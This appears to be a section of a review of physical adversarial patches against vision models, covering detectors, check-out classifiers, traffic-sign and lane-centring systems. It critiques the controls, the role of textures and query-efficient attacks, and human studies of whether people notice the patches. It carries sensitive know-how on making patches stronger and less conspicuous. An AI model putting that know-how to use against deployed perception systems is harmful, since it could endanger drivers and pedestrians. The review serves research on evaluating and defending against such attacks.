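Even the unoptimised reference design caused many of the object detectors' failures. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that between half and nine tenths of their raw success against detectors came from the presence of an object rather than its optimised pattern. Their figures support this range for three of the four detectors. The reference design's success rate was about two thirds of the attack's for RetinaNet, and between 59% and 92% of the attack's for FCOS and YOLOv8n, depending on the palette. For Faster R-CNN, it was only 34% to 38%.

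Many of the attacks also succeeded only narrowly. In the RetinaNet examples the team shows, the vehicle's score started between 0.57 and 0.90. Where the attack left a detection below the 0.50 threshold, that detection still scored between 0.42 and 0.49, so a system with a slightly lower threshold would have kept it.

How much a constraint appears to weaken an attack can depend on the control used. On SegFormer-B0, a plain grey square of the same size had a success rate of 0.082, compared with 0.001 for the unoptimised decal. The decal resembles a cargo marking, which may help the model recognise a vehicle. On the box truck, the decal increased the overlap with the true outline in 98% of views, by 0.153 on average, while the grey square increased it by 0.085.

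| Control | Net success, free patch | Net success, printable patch | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised decal | 0.264 | 0.126 | 48% |
| Grey square | 0.183 | 0.045 | 25% |

For the same two patches, printability thus appears to have reduced the attack's net effect by either half or three quarters, depending on the control. The unoptimised decal is the better control for measuring what the optimisation added to that design, while the grey square is better for testing whether an attacker gained anything over covering the roof with a plain sheet.

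A control matters most when the attack is weak. Wei and colleagues tested ACAP on five person detectors, with an unaltered cartoon as the control. They optimised the patch only on YOLOv2, where AP without a patch was 100%. The last column assumes it was also 100% on the other detectors.

| Detector | Cartoon | ACAP | Share of the fall in AP that the cartoon also causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 89.91% | 45.92% | 19% |
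| YOLOv3-tiny | 81.41% | 42.84% | 33% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.06% | 88.34% | 42% |
| YOLOv3 | 87.95% | 79.75% | 60% |
| YOLOv5 | 87.67% | 83.47% | 75% |

A paper that reported only the ACAP column could present the 16.5-point fall on YOLOv5 as successful transfer, although the cartoon alone causes 12.3 of those points. The same omission would matter much less on YOLOv2, so it would be wrong to subtract a fixed share from every result that lacks a control. Such results are most doubtful when the effect is modest, especially in transfer tests and with large patches.

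ACAP's physical test also had a control, a person in a shirt with the original cartoon who stood beside the person wearing the patch on a T-shirt. In the frames Wei's team shows from three scenes, the detector found only the control. The team gives no success rate, so the frames show that the effect can occur but not how often.

### Textures as a starting point

Style losses can also help an attack. In *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) used one to choose where to start optimising a patch against classifiers that recognise products at a shop's check-out.

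One attack started with 200 photographs that the classifier mislabelled or labelled with low confidence. It then generated an image whose Gram matrices matched those of the photographs, while a second loss kept the classifier's confidence in its label low. The parts of this image that most affected the classifier's output became the initial patch. The main optimisation had no style term, so the finished patch could differ from the original texture. The patch covered about 0.4% of the attacked image.

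To test how the initial pattern affects attack strength, the team optimised six patches on ResNet-152 and kept all other settings identical. Lower remaining accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Initial pattern | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Texture from hard photographs | 5.42% |
| One hard photograph | 16.11% |
| White square | 17.67% |
| Random noise | 18.96% |
| Pattern from an earlier attack, PD-UA | 21.10% |
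| Texture from easy photographs | 24.09% |

All six patches were optimised for the same objective over the same permitted set, so each search could in principle have found the same best patch. The differences between the patches therefore come from the search. The texture from easily recognised photographs gave the worst result, so texture was not enough by itself.

Liu and colleagues suggest that hard photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, where a small change is enough to alter the label. They found that their initial texture needed fewer optimisation steps than the alternatives to change class, which fits this explanation but does not rule out others. Training also stopped after at most 50 passes through the data, so a longer search might have reduced the gap.

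The advantage carried over to only some of the other models. On ResNet-101, the patch reduced accuracy to 22.24%, compared with 51.26% for the strongest competing patch. On VGG-16, it reduced accuracy to 73.72%, almost the same as the 73.82% for Brown and colleagues' patch.

The printed patch reduced product search accuracy from 100% to 56.25% on Taobao and from 95% to 55% on JD, two Chinese shopping platforms. The team took 80 photographs of four products without patches, then photographed them with patches from the same range of angles and distances. They did not test a plain sticker, so covering part of the product may account for some of the fall. The result is still useful evidence of transfer, because they optimised the patch without access to either platform's model.

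### Textures that make the search shorter

An attacker who can see only a model's output scores has no gradient to follow. Each trial image requires one query, and an unconstrained patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to set. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) made this search manageable by limiting the patches to a dictionary of ready-made textures.

To build the dictionary, they computed Gram matrices for photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, masking out the parts that did not help a network recognise the object. They grouped each class's matrices into 30 clusters and generated one texture image from the centre of each cluster. For each patch, the attack then only has to choose a texture, which piece to cut from it, and where to paste that piece. A reinforcement learning program makes these choices separately for each image, learning from the scores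 its earlier choices earned.

Yang's team compared the textures with single-colour rectangles, whose size the program could also change. The results are for ResNet-50 on 1,000 images.

| Goal | Patches | Outcome | Image area covered | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Grey | 0.0% accuracy left | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Any wrong label | One colour each | 0.0% accuracy left | 5.41% | 9,681 |
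| Any wrong label | Textured | 0.3% accuracy left | 3.10% | 983 |
| A chosen label | One colour each | 25.9% success | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| A chosen label | Textured | 99.7% success | 9.97% | 8,643 |

Plain rectangular patches and textured patches can both stop the classifier from giving the correct label, but the textured ones need about a tenth of the queries. The difference is much greater when the attacker wants a particular label. A plain rectangle mainly hides information, while a texture taken from photographs of lionfish adds evidence for "lionfish".

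The results support the conclusion that when queries are limited, an attacker can do better with a small set of useful patterns than with a large set they can't search properly. They do not show that textured patches beat free-pixel patches, because the team did not test free-pixel patches under the same query limit. An attacker with gradients would also have less need for the dictionary.

Against a network trained to resist small perturbations, plain coloured rectangles reduced accuracy to zero while covering only 0.48% of the image. Textured patches covered at least 2.91%, but again needed only about a tenth as many queries. The difference in area is partly because each textured patch had a fixed size, while the rectangles could shrink.

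### Does texture bias explain this?

Both studies connect their results to the texture bias of convolutional networks, which Geirhos and colleagues described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). A network with a strong texture bias might label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. If textured patches are effective because of this bias, a network that relies more on shape should resist them better.

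Yang and colleagues tested this prediction on a network that Geirhos's team had trained to rely on shape. Its training images came from ImageNet, but style transfer had replaced their textures at random while keeping the objects' shapes, so texture was a poor guide to the correct label.

The shape-trained network was hardly more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50. Attacking it took 1% to 7% more patch area and 2% to 11% more queries, depending on the settings. The textured patches reduced its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.5% or less, and produced a chosen label in 96.3% to 100% of cases.

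This result is evidence against the idea that textured patches work only because networks rely more on texture than on shape. A network can learn to use shape on ordinary photographs and still respond strongly to an unusual local pattern. The attack also adapts to each image and can keep adding patches until it succeeds, so it may overcome a moderate difference between the networks. Results from one shape-trained network cannot rule out a role for texture bias.

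It is also unclear whether textures help as much against transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image. The victim models with known architectures in *PatchAttack*, the check-out study and the ACAP tests were all convolutional networks.

Appearance constraints do not prevent attacks on transformers. IAP, for example, succeeded against a Swin transformer in 99.4% of cases. Shrestha and colleagues attacked two segmentation models with the same decoder but different backbones, the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. With the same constraints and full access to each model, net success was 0.056 on Swin-T and 0.152 on ConvNeXt-T.

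This single pair of runs suggests that Swin-T was harder to attack, but texture bias is only one possible reason. The original search on Swin-T had failed, so differences in the search could still affect the comparison. SegFormer-B0 is also a transformer, and the printable decal had a net success of 0.126 on it. A more direct test would run the textured and single-colour attacks on both kinds of network and check whether texture saves fewer queries on transformers.

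### Which styles attack best

The choice of style can affect attack strength as much as the decision to use one. Wei and colleagues trained ACAP with six style images and made patches from the same five cartoons in each style. Averaged over the cartoons, AP on YOLOv2 ranged from 45.94% to 77.84% across the styles. Averaged over the styles, AP differed by only about 3 points across the cartoons, so changing the style affected AP about ten times as much as changing the cartoon.

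They concluded that saturated, colourful styles make stronger attacks. The table lists the five styles for which they discuss both measures. A sixth style, Candy, had an AP of 57.59%.

| Style | AP | Saturation | Colourfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 45.94% | 97 | 68 |
| Color | 49.07% | 110 | 62 |
| Starry Night | 60.27% | 121 | 58 |
| Feathers | 71.06% | 64 | 54 |
| Mosaic | 77.84% | 66 | 47 |

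The figures support only half of this conclusion. Ranking the five styles by colourfulness, a measure of how rich a picture's colours are, gives the same order as ranking them by attack strength. Ranking them by saturation does not, because Starry Night is the most saturated but only third in attack strength.

Even the link with colourfulness may have another cause. Wei's team used the same loss weights for every style, and they note that Feathers needs a larger attack weight than Candy to work well. The style loss may have restricted some patches more than others just because their Gram matrices differ in scale. Choosing weights so that each patch matched its style equally closely would make the comparison fairer. The table also lacks a control for each style, such as the same cartoon in that style without an attack loss.

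The decal study's tests of different inks are another reason not to conclude that brighter colours generally make stronger patches. In that study, making the palette more vivid than the printer's measured colours did not strengthen the attack, and all three palettes with randomly changed hues had lower success rates. The two studies differ in almost every other respect, including the victim model and the view, so neither refutes the other.

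### Different constraints on the same detectors

Yan and colleagues divide natural-looking patches into those with a fixed style, those based on a chosen picture, and those drawn from a generative model. They compare examples on six detectors, using photographs from the INRIA Person dataset. The table shows AP for four methods when the attacker optimises the patch on the same detector it is tested on. DAP uses a chosen picture, NAP (2021) a GAN, and DM-NAP (2025) a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. Diff-NAT also uses a diffusion model but lets the optimiser change the kind of object the patch depicts.

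| Detector | DAP | NAP | DM-NAP | Diff-NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 32.63% | – | 28.51% | 22.87% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 6.54% | 10.02% | 8.21% | 5.63% |
| YOLOv4 | 24.65% | 22.63% | 14.95% | 13.71% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 16.98% | 23.70% | 23.15% | 9.64% |
| Faster R-CNN | – | 42.47% | 37.71% | 31.99% |

The type of constraint does not determine which attack is stronger. DAP beats DM-NAP on the two tiny detectors and loses to it on the two full-sized ones. Matching a single picture, as DAP does, is not necessarily a tighter constraint than using a diffusion model. DAP's similarity term is only a penalty, so the optimiser can move away from the picture, whereas a generative model restricts the patch to images it can produce.

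Diff-NAT is the strongest attack in every row, but not in every transfer test. Patches optimised on YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv2's AP to 22.59% with DM-NAP, but only to 30.06% with Diff-NAT.

The evidence comparing a fixed style with a chosen picture is much weaker. It rests on results for YOLOv2, where Yan's team lists an AP of 63.83% for the cartoon-based *Legitimate Adversarial Patches* and 48.62% for UPC, which starts from a natural image. Wei and colleagues report 43.07% for the cartoon patch on the same detector, which would reverse the order. The two figures for the cartoon patch are supposed to describe the same method but differ by more than 20 points, so details of the patch or the test evidently matter more than the type of constraint.

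The figures for UPC and DAP also match those in the DAP paper to two decimal places. Yan's team probably copied them instead of repeating the tests, in which case patch size and other conditions may differ between columns. The table includes neither an unconstrained patch nor a control of the same size, so it can't show how much any of the constraints weakens the attack.

An experiment in Diff-NAT comes closer to testing the argument about smaller sets. On YOLOv3, AP was 56.53% when the text prompt limited the model to pictures of a dog, and 22.87% when the optimiser could also change the subject. The second set of images contains the first and produced the stronger attack, as the argument predicts.

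But other changes had effects of a similar size. With a dog still as the subject, raising the resolution from 256 to 512 pixels lowered AP from 56.53% to 24.24%. Yan's team attributes this to the diffusion model working better at the higher resolution. At 512 pixels, AP was 25.35% with a prompt for an astronaut on a horse and 60.11% with one for a field of sunflowers, so testing only the sunflower prompt might have suggested that natural-looking patches are weak.

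## Whether people notice the patches

A patch is inconspicuous if people don't notice it, but researchers often support this claim only with pictures or similarity scores. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty described their attack as natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support this. Only five tested the claim with people, and their methods differed widely.

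### Naturalness, resemblance and suspicion

Studies of how patches look often mix three questions: whether the image looks natural, whether the patch resembles its reference image, and whether a passer-by would notice the patch or find it suspicious.

A patch can match its reference image and look realistic but still be noticed. A perfectly printed cartoon sticker on a stop sign matches its reference exactly, so it would score highly on any similarity measure. A photograph of the sign also looks realistic, because people do put stickers on signs. But a driver may well notice the sticker, and a road worker may remove it. A smear of dirt on the same sign might attract no attention, even though it resembles no particular picture.

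People can also notice something without suspecting it, as they do with most prints on T-shirts. The more people see a patch, the less suspicion it can arouse in each of them if it is to go unreported. If each passer-by independently had a 1% chance of reporting a patch, the chance of at least one report after 200 passers-by would be 87%.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) studies patterns that make a recognition system report a stop sign where there is none. Besides looking realistic, such a pattern must not look like a stop sign to people. In a study with 121 participants, 63% found an earlier attack containing the word "STOP" realistic, but 68% identified it as a stop sign, so it met only the realism requirement.

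The same paper introduces a method called DiffSign. It attributes DiffSign's good realism ratings to elements such as pandas, which make the patterns look like everyday artwork. A panda pattern beside a road could look realistic for this reason and still attract a driver's attention.

### How natural AdvCam's images look

Duan and colleagues tested how natural AdvCam, their style-transfer attack, looked to 130 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants saw one image at a time, in random order, and labelled each "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic". They made 1,953 judgements.

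| Images | Judged "natural and realistic" |
|---|---|
| AdvCam | 80.7% |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD), limited to 16 levels out of 255 | 77.3% |
| Unconstrained patch | 19.0% |

The gap of more than 60 percentage points between AdvCam and the unconstrained patch is far too large to be due to chance, but the 3.4-point gap between AdvCam and PGD could easily be. The smaller gap is about 1.6 standard errors if the judgements were independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because each participant made about 15 judgements. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as PGD, which the figures support.

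The 80.7% covers only successful attacks, because Duan and colleagues attacked 150 photographs with each method and removed the failures before showing the images to people. AdvCam raises the weight on the attack until it succeeds, so the 28 images on which it failed had reached the highest weight and probably looked the least natural. If participants had rejected all 28, AdvCam's share would have been about 66%. Removing failures is reasonable for finding out how successful attacks look, but it hides part of the trade-off between appearance and attack strength.

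The style images also came from the object's own category, so a backpack took its style from a photograph of another backpack. This is an easy case because the new texture already suits the object. The study therefore gives little evidence about AdvCam's stained street signs or its Pikachu logo.

Participants saw digital images instead of photographs of printed patches. This matters especially for PGD, which needed much larger and more visible changes to work in print. AdvCam's colours and fine texture could also change in print.

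Finally, Duan and colleagues report no rating for unaltered photographs, so their results don't show how much less natural AdvCam makes a photograph look. The drop in ratings would be very small if participants had called 82% of unaltered photographs natural, but large if they had called 98% natural.

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) includes this baseline. Its attack imitates natural damage to traffic signs. In the study, 32 participants each rated ten groups of images for realism on a five-point scale. Each group contained a real sign and examples of three attacks, and participants did not know which method had produced each image.

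The paper reports that people rated its damaged signs as nearly as realistic as real ones. Ratings differed clearly across the four kinds of image ($\chi^2 = 72.33$ with three degrees of freedom), but that result could come entirely from the two competing attacks, which use lasers and shadows. The test therefore does not establish that the simulated damage looks as realistic as a real sign. Showing that would require an estimate of the difference between the ratings for damaged and real signs, along with its uncertainty.

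### Finding the altered image in a pair

Dutta and Zhang asked people to detect the alteration directly. Their 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of images, with a clean photograph and an altered version in each pair. Ten of the altered versions were made with IAP and ten with PGD confined to a patch. For each pair, participants could choose one image as adversarial, or answer that both looked clean or both looked adversarial.

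Participants identified the altered image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs (about 12 of 280 judgements) and 94.5% of the PGD pairs (about 265 of 280).

The PGD result seems to conflict with AdvCam's study. Both studies limited changes to 16 levels, but AdvCam's participants called 77.3% of the PGD images natural, while Dutta and Zhang's participants found almost all of the ones they were shown. Part of the explanation is probably that Dutta and Zhang's participants also saw a clean copy, which makes a faint texture easy to spot even in an image that might seem natural by itself. They also knew what adversarial changes tend to look like, and the PGD patches they saw were confined to a square, whose edges may have been visible.

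A passer-by has no clean copy of the scene and usually isn't looking for an attack. Participants in the IAP test had both advantages, so their low detection rate is strong evidence that IAP's changes are hard to see on a screen. The evidence would be stronger if participants had been forced to choose one image in each pair, because the option "both clean" let them ignore a slight suspicion. The test did not include IAP's printed stickers.

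### Whether drivers would take control

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on whether patches arouse suspicion. Its road-surface patches imitate dirt on a road repair and are designed to make an automated lane-centring system steer a car out of its lane. The optimiser can only add shades of grey, must keep the dirt darker than the lane markings, and must leave any markings under the patch unchanged. A weighted penalty also limits how much the dirt brightens the surface.

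These patches were 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long in the main tests, which is far too large to escape notice, so the important question is whether a driver sees a reason to take control.

Sato and colleagues recruited 100 people with driving experience through Mechanical Turk and told them the survey was about road surfaces, without mentioning security. The participants imagined riding with the lane-centring system switched on. They saw still images from the driver's position at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack would succeed, and said whether they would take over driving at each one. For comparison, they answered the same questions about a road patch without the dirt pattern.

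With the weakest penalty on brightness, fewer than 20% of people would have taken over driving 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, and fewer than 25% would have done so 1 second before. With the two stronger penalties, fewer than 15% would have taken over at 2.5 seconds, a rate similar to that for the clean patch. Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as the average driver's reaction time, so a driver who decides later may be too late. The stronger penalties barely weakened the attack, which still succeeded in at least 97.5% of 80 simulated scenarios.

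This design improves on a naturalness rating because the clean patch makes it possible to separate suspicion of any road repair from suspicion of the attack pattern, and because participants did not know they were looking for an attack. However, the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference between the patches. A rate of 15% among 100 people has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 23%, although comparing the same people's answers to both patches would be more precise.

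The rates also depend on who took part. Sato and colleagues accepted only people who would leave the system in control on the original road. This screened out careless answers, but probably also some cautious drivers, so the results apply to people who already trust the system.

The participants answered questions about still images from one local road, and people may behave differently in a moving car. Sato and colleagues expect lower take-over rates in practice, partly because patches on highways are further away and therefore less noticeable. But real danger could make drivers more cautious than the survey participants were.

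Sato and colleagues extend the result to pedestrians, arguing that more than 75% of people did not find the patch suspicious at a similar distance. The survey question does not support this, because a driver might find a patch odd but not dangerous enough to take control, while a pedestrian with the same doubt could report it.

### Ratings of camouflaged vehicles

Duan, Dutta, Sato and their co-authors each tested their own attack. Li and colleagues instead compared five existing attacks (AdvCam, UPC, CAMOU, MeshAdv and DAS) under the same conditions in their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset. These attacks cover vehicles with adversarial patterns, which is closer to full camouflage than to a printed patch, so the ratings may not apply to a small sticker.

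The dataset contains 2,688 images from the driving simulator CARLA. They show the five attacks, an unaltered vehicle and a vehicle with harmless paintwork from different distances and angles, against two backgrounds and at two light levels. Each of the 126 participants, recruited on a university campus, viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds each and rated the naturalness of each one from 1 to 5 after viewing it. An eye tracker recorded about 60 gaze points per second while they looked. Every image has ratings from at least ten people.

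Unaltered vehicles received a mean rating of 3.93, while the most natural attack, MeshAdv, received 2.77. AdvCam therefore looked much less natural here than one might expect from its own study. The two results are compatible, because a Pikachu pattern on a car is a harder case than the texture of one backpack on another. Even the unaltered images did not receive full marks, perhaps because they came from a simulator, so a clean baseline is important for comparison.

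The picture used to constrain the attack significantly affected how natural the patch was rated. A cat was rated the most natural. It raised the rating by 8.09% when it replaced UPC's bird, 6.01% when it replaced AdvCam's Pikachu, and 5.04% when it replaced the smile used by DAS. The original bird and Pikachu pictures were not available, so Li and colleagues used similar ones.

Viewing conditions mattered more, changing naturalness by up to 34.73%. Vehicles looked more natural from further away, in brighter light, and at certain angles, while the background made no significant difference. Distance also weakens many patches, so they may be harder to notice at the distances where they are least effective.

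These conditions affected some attacks more than others. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at a distance of 10 metres and from some angles. A study that uses a single view can therefore rank two attacks in the wrong order, even if it tests both in the same way.

Participants gave lower ratings to images in which their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that draw people's eyes away from the vehicle. However, the correlation does not show that drawing gaze away would make the vehicle look more natural, since a strange pattern may separately attract attention and lower the rating. DAS was designed partly to avoid human attention, but participants' gaze did not differ noticeably between DAS and the other attacks.

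### How well similarity scores agree with people

Li and colleagues also used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether automatic measures ranked the images in the same order as people did. The correlation is 1 for the same order, 0 for no consistent relation and -1 for the opposite order. They repeated the test on 504 real photographs with new human ratings.

| Measure | Simulated images | Real photographs |
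|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| PSNR, based on squared pixel differences | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | -0.27 |
| E-LPIPS, which adds random transformations to LPIPS | 0.41 | -0.38 |
| HyperIQA, a general predictor of image quality | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DPA, the predictor by Li and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.43 |

SSIM scores agreed only moderately with people's judgments, and LPIPS scores hardly agreed with them at all on the simulated images. Li and colleagues advise against using either measure to show that a physical attack looks natural, although they consider SSIM the best existing measure when no predictor trained on suitable ratings is available.

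LPIPS measures distance, so it should fall as naturalness rises. A negative correlation would therefore be a good sign, unless the researchers had already reversed the scores. Either way, the correlation changes sign between simulated and real images, so it is not dependable.

One reason may be that SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with a reference. A simulator can render the same view with and without the attack, but two real photographs rarely line up exactly, and slight shifts change the scores. Li and colleagues suggest another reason, that adversarial patterns distort the features that some measures extract with neural networks. This could help explain the LPIPS results, but not the SSIM results, because SSIM uses no network.

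Scores for a whole image also favour small patches, as in the traffic-sign tests by Ji and colleagues. Measuring only the patch area avoids this problem, but it doesn't establish what people can see. Dutta and Zhang's participants usually found PGD patches that had an SSIM of about 0.8 within the patch area.

DPA, the predictor by Li and colleagues, needs no reference image. It is a neural network that estimates how likely people are to give each of the five ratings, and its training also rewards it for relying on the parts of the image that people looked at. The same type of network reached a correlation of 0.69 without the training terms for gaze and the distribution of ratings, about 0.71 or 0.72 with either term, and 0.75 with both.

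Most of DPA's advantage over SSIM seems to come from training on ratings of this kind of attack, since HyperIQA's correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.73 after the same training. But on real photographs, DPA's correlation fell to 0.43, only slightly above HyperIQA's. That may be enough to reject some very conspicuous designs, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar ones.

### The naturalness score for MVPatch

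Zhou and colleagues combine two similarity measures into a naturalness score for MVPatch, their universal patch with a reference-image penalty. The score compares the patch's closeness to its reference with that of two controls, a flat grey square and random noise. Their published values fit

$$N = 100\left[0.7\,\frac{C_g+C_n}{2} + 0.3\,\frac{E_g+E_n}{2}\right]$$

where

$$C_g = \frac{c-c_g}{1-c_g}, \qquad E_g = \frac{e_g-e}{e_g}$$

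Here $c$ is the patch's cosine similarity to the reference, $e$ is its Euclidean distance from the reference, and $c_g$ and $e_g$ are the values for the grey square. $C_n$ and $E_n$ are defined the same way, with noise in place of the grey square. Each of the four parts is 1 for an exact copy of the reference and 0 for a patch that is no closer to the reference than the control is.

For the patch that Zhou and colleagues chose, the two cosine parts average 0.814 and the two distance parts average 0.637, so the score is $100(0.7 \times 0.814 + 0.3 \times 0.637)$, or 76.1. Across the weights they tested, the score rose from 35.6 for the loosest match to 81.0 for the closest.

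The lower end of this scale is misleading. Zhou and colleagues list both controls as 0, but the same calculation gives about 27 for the grey square and -69 for the noise. The patch that scored 35.6 is therefore only about 9 points better than the grey square.

The score can rank patches made from the same reference by how closely they match it. It is less suitable for comparing patches made from different references, because a low-contrast picture already has a high cosine similarity to grey. It also can't show whether a patch suits its surroundings, since the unaltered reference scores 100 wherever it is placed.

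Zhou and colleagues link the score to human judgement using feedback from 20 participants, who generally perceived patches scoring above 75 as more natural. The researchers give no ratings to support this threshold, so it is hard to tell how sharp it is or whether it would hold for another picture.

### Judging a patch by the score it was optimised for

Any similarity score, such as LPIPS, becomes less informative once an optimiser has used it. MVPatch's naturalness score is calculated partly from the same distance that its penalty reduces, so the rise from 35.6 to 81.0 mainly confirms that a heavier penalty brought the patch closer to the reference.

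A similarity measure gives better evidence when the patch was not optimised for it. IAP's objective used neither LPIPS nor SSIM, but its patches scored closer to the original than PGD's on both, in agreement with the participants' judgements. However, this comparison covers only two methods on digital photographs, and the PAN results show that the same measures can fail on vehicles seen from different angles.

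Trained predictors have the same weakness. Li and colleagues made early attempts to use DPA to make attacks look more natural, and a high DPA rating would be poor evidence that patches made this way look natural to people. A vision-language model could rate an image on more detailed criteria, such as whether a cartoon belongs on a stop sign. But a patch could also mislead this kind of model, since the patches in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* caused errors in compact vision-language models. Its ratings would need checking against human ratings of both clean and attacked scenes.

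The expense of human ratings is a good reason not to collect them at each of several thousand optimisation steps, but a weaker reason not to test the finished patch. Li and colleagues paid 126 participants $15 each, or $1,890 in total, for ratings and gaze recordings covering all 2,688 simulated images. Researchers can also object that human ratings depend on the setting.

People's ratings of how noticeable a patch is depend on the setting, so a rating from one distance or angle may not hold at another. This is an even bigger problem for scores that compare a patch only with its reference picture and ignore the scene. Human studies can partly address it by showing several views and including both the clean scene and the unaltered reference picture.

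Testing suspicion also requires participants who do not know that the study is about an attack. Researchers could give them an unrelated task, such as counting parked cars, on a street containing the printed patch, and ask them afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual.
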